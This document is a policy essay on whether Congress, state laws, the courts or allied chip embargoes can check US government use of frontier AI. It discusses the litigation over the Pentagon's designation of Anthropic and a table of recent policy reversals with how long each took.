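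The department had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. On 27 August, a federal court in California set aside the designation under one of them. That statute defines a supply-chain risk as sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and the court found that openly enforcing a contract's limits was neither. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the other. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this second statute also covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the supplier's motive.

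On that reading, the government could apply the label to other developers that train safety restrictions into models they sell to it. The ruling does not require the government to do so, and it does not stop a developer from restricting how civilian customers use its models.

Anthropic was therefore able to refuse, publicly and in court, and it stayed in business. Its refusal may not have restrained the government, because OpenAI, Google and xAI also had Pentagon contracts and the department could turn to them. If each of four suppliers independently had a 50 per cent chance of refusing a particular request, the chance that all four would refuse would be about 6 per cent. A developer that refuses alone avoids acting against its own principles and may alert the public, but only a common position among developers or a law would deny the government the capability. If the government merged the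 developers into one project, as some supporters of concentration propose, there might be no private company left to object.

### Congress, states and courts

Congress could turn voluntary commitments into law, most dependably through the annual defence bill, which it almost always passes. In 2026 a coalition led by FDD Action pressed for tighter export controls in the next defence bill. Such controls would make US policy towards China more consistent, but they would not make the government more careful with its own developers.

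The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 cannot change federal law quickly. The new members take their seats in January 2027, and Trump can veto bills until January 2029, with a two-thirds vote of both chambers needed to override him. A chamber controlled by his opponents can still hold hearings, demand documents and withhold money. The Senate's questioning of Jensen Huang about smuggled chips showed that hearings have some effect.

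State safety laws do not depend on the president, but Congress can override them. *The Mythos Recall and the Global AI Sovereignty Debate* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a draft bill, which a Republican and a Democrat published in June, that would block state laws on the development of frontier models. The bill's effect on safety would depend on whether the federal rules were stricter than the state laws they replaced.

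Courts have been slow and, in Anthropic's case, divided. The Washington appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation during the case. It judged that the harm to Anthropic was mainly financial and gave more weight to military procurement during a conflict. Courts tend to defer to the executive on national security, which a government would probably cite to justify most misuses of frontier AI.

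### Allies that make chips and machines

The Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea could in principle punish reckless American behaviour by withholding supplies. They would not all have to agree, since a modern AI chip needs contributions from several of them. But some embargoes would take effect much sooner than others. A Korean embargo on memory would reduce the output of finished processors within months. A Dutch refusal to sell lithography machines would first affect TSMC's factories in Taiwan, and American developers might not notice for years.

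Chips already in American data centres would keep running during an embargo. Suppose a developer normally doubles its compute each year. After six months without new chips, it would have about 70 per cent of the compute it had expected. If each doubling of compute is worth 3.25 months of progress, the developer would be set back by only about a month and a half. An embargo is therefore a poor response to an emergency, though the threat of a long one could influence American policy over several years.

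Using the threat would also be risky for the allies, because Taiwan depends on American weapons, South Korea and Japan have American troops on their territory, and ASML's machines contain American components that Washington can restrict in turn. Taiwan has the most power over chip production of any ally, but perhaps also the strongest reason not to use it. Britain has less leverage. When members of the House of Lords asked about dependence on American AI, a minister said the government wanted to build strength in "technologies that no one else can do without".

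### Can a democracy correct its mistakes in time?

Defenders of concentration can accept all this and reply that the United States, unlike China, has ways to correct its mistakes. Companies can criticise an order and sue over it, and voters can remove the government that issued it. The response to the June order supports this argument. More than 120 security specialists protested, allied leaders complained, and Commerce lifted the controls within three weeks.

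Recent reversals took very different lengths of time:

| Earlier decision | How it changed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order on Fable and Mythos | Commerce lifted it after negotiations | 18 days |
| April 2025 ban on H20 sales | White House reversed it after lobbying by Nvidia | 3 months |
| March 2026 designation of Anthropic | California court set aside one of its two legal grounds | Nearly 6 months |
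| May 2025 withdrawal of the global chip rule | BIS issued a narrower replacement | 18 months |
| January 2025 revocation of Biden's order | No general reporting duty had replaced it by December 2026 | More than 22 months |

In the first three cases, a large company wanted a restriction removed. In the last two, the government had dropped a restriction, and restoring it took much longer or did not happen. Five cases are too few to prove a rule, and the government can also act quickly against a company, as it did in June. Still, the pattern is a bad sign for the safety argument, which depends on Washington restoring limits if it has relaxed them too far.

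AI may also change faster than elections and courts can respond. The courts took roughly six months to decide Anthropic's case, which is about as long as the American lead over China. If automated research compressed years of progress into a few months, as Davidson thinks possible, a court or a new Congress could do little in that time. If progress stays closer to its present pace for another decade, voters will have several chances to replace a careless government, and the defenders' reply becomes much stronger.

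Elections can also remove a careful government. Amodei hopes to widen the American lead over three to five years, a period that includes a change of president in January 2029. If each of two successive administrations independently has a 60 per cent chance of being careful, the chance that both are is 36 per cent. Biden's 2023 order lasted less than 15 months. A statute would be harder for a new president to undo because repeal takes a vote in both chambers, but the same requirement has so far kept Congress from passing one.
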